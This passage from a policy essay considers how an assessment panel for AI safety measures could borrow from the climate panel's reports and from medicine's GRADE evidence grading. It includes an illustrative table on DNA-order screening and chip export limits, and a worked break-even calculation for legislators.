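The panel's 2022 report on mitigation estimates how much each of dozens of options, such as solar power and protecting forests, could cut emissions by 2030 and at what cost per tonne. It also concludes, with "medium confidence", that existing policies were already preventing several billion tonnes of emissions a year. Governments can use these estimates without the panel telling them which options to choose.

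A separate working group gives remedies their own authors and report, so they don't have to share pages with the dangers. It is harder to say whether this has lowered emissions, since governments had many other reasons to act.

The panel avoids prescribing policy, but politics still affects its reports. Governments approve the summary of each report line by line, and in 2014 they removed much of what the mitigation summary said about international cooperation. The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on that subject, protested publicly. Governments could well do the same to an AI panel that assessed treaties. Other critics said many of the panel's scenarios relied on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide with methods that hardly existed yet, which made ambitious targets look easier to reach. A report on AI would make the same mistake if it assumed that developers will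 soon have a reliable way to align their models.

The biggest difference is that climate scientists have a common unit. Warming depends closely on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people emit, so a tonne prevented by a tax reduces warming as much as a tonne prevented by a wind farm. Nobody can add up a blocked jailbreak and a delayed training run in this way. The climate panel also takes five to seven years to complete a full set of reports. On that schedule, a report on AI safeguards would describe models that few people still used.

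### Medicine: grading the evidence

More than 100 medical organisations use a system called GRADE to tell doctors how far to trust the evidence for a treatment. It rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts as low. Reviewers then lower the grade if the studies are biased, inconsistent or imprecise, if they concern different patients or outcomes from the ones of interest, or if unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large.

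Reviewers grade the evidence for each outcome separately, so they may rate the evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure as high-certainty and the evidence that it prevents deaths as low-certainty. They also rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, which depends on costs and what patients value.

The World Health Organization changed its procedures after critics showed in 2007 that it relied heavily on expert opinion. It set up a committee to review its guidelines and adopted GRADE, a system for rating evidence. Even so, more than half of the strong recommendations it issued from 2007 to 2012 rested on evidence graded low or very low. Critics point out that reviewers can grade the same studies differently, and that the system undervalues evidence on public health measures such as smoking bans, which researchers can rarely test in randomised trials.

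That last criticism applies even more to AI. The evidence that any measure prevents a catastrophe would be graded very low, so an overall grade wouldn't help a legislator choose between measures. Separate grades would help more, because the evidence on compliance can be much better than the evidence on catastrophes. The rule about different patients would be useful too. The laboratory trial with novices, for instance, was randomised, but it tested models from mid-2025, so a reviewer should lower its grade as evidence about the models of late 2026.

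### What could a report say about each measure?

An assessment could combine these methods in a short entry for each measure, covering the risk it targets, its expected effect, likely compliance, how it could backfire and the certainty of the evidence. The table gives two examples based on the studies described earlier. The grades are illustrative, since no panel has applied GRADE to these measures.

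| | Mandatory screening of DNA orders | American limits on AI chip sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Target risk | An epidemic that people cause with made-to-order DNA | A catastrophe caused by AI from Chinese developers (the official aim is national security) |
| Expected effect | Forecasts imply a 68% cut if developers also keep weights private; the share due to screening is unknown | Unknown, and partly dependent on how American developers use their lead |
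| Likely compliance | Companies already screen about 80% of orders | Smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power |
| Possible backfire | A leaked list of dangerous sequences could guide attackers | Scarcity could lead to efficient methods that developers everywhere copy |
| Certainty of evidence | Very low for the effect, moderate for compliance | Very low for the effect, low for compliance |

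Each entry should state its date and baseline, and give ranges where experts disagree. Even wide ranges can be enough to decide some votes. Suppose a panel reports that 50–70% of the work would comply with a licensing law, that the law would remove 20–40% of the risk from those who comply, and that backfire would add 0–5%. The effect e is then between 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05 and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If the law costs 20 and the loss L is 10,000, the break-even probability is between 0.7% and 4%. A legislator who puts the risk at 5% can vote for the law without waiting for better evidence, and one who puts it at 0.5% can vote against it. More research on the law could change the vote of a legislator who puts the risk at 2%.

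The entries would improve faster if governments collected data before a measure took effect. For example, the new American rule on renting chips abroad has a grace period, and until it ends, officials can still record how much computing power Chinese companies rent and in which countries. Without those figures, nobody will be able to tell in 2028 whether the rule reduced the renting or just moved it elsewhere.
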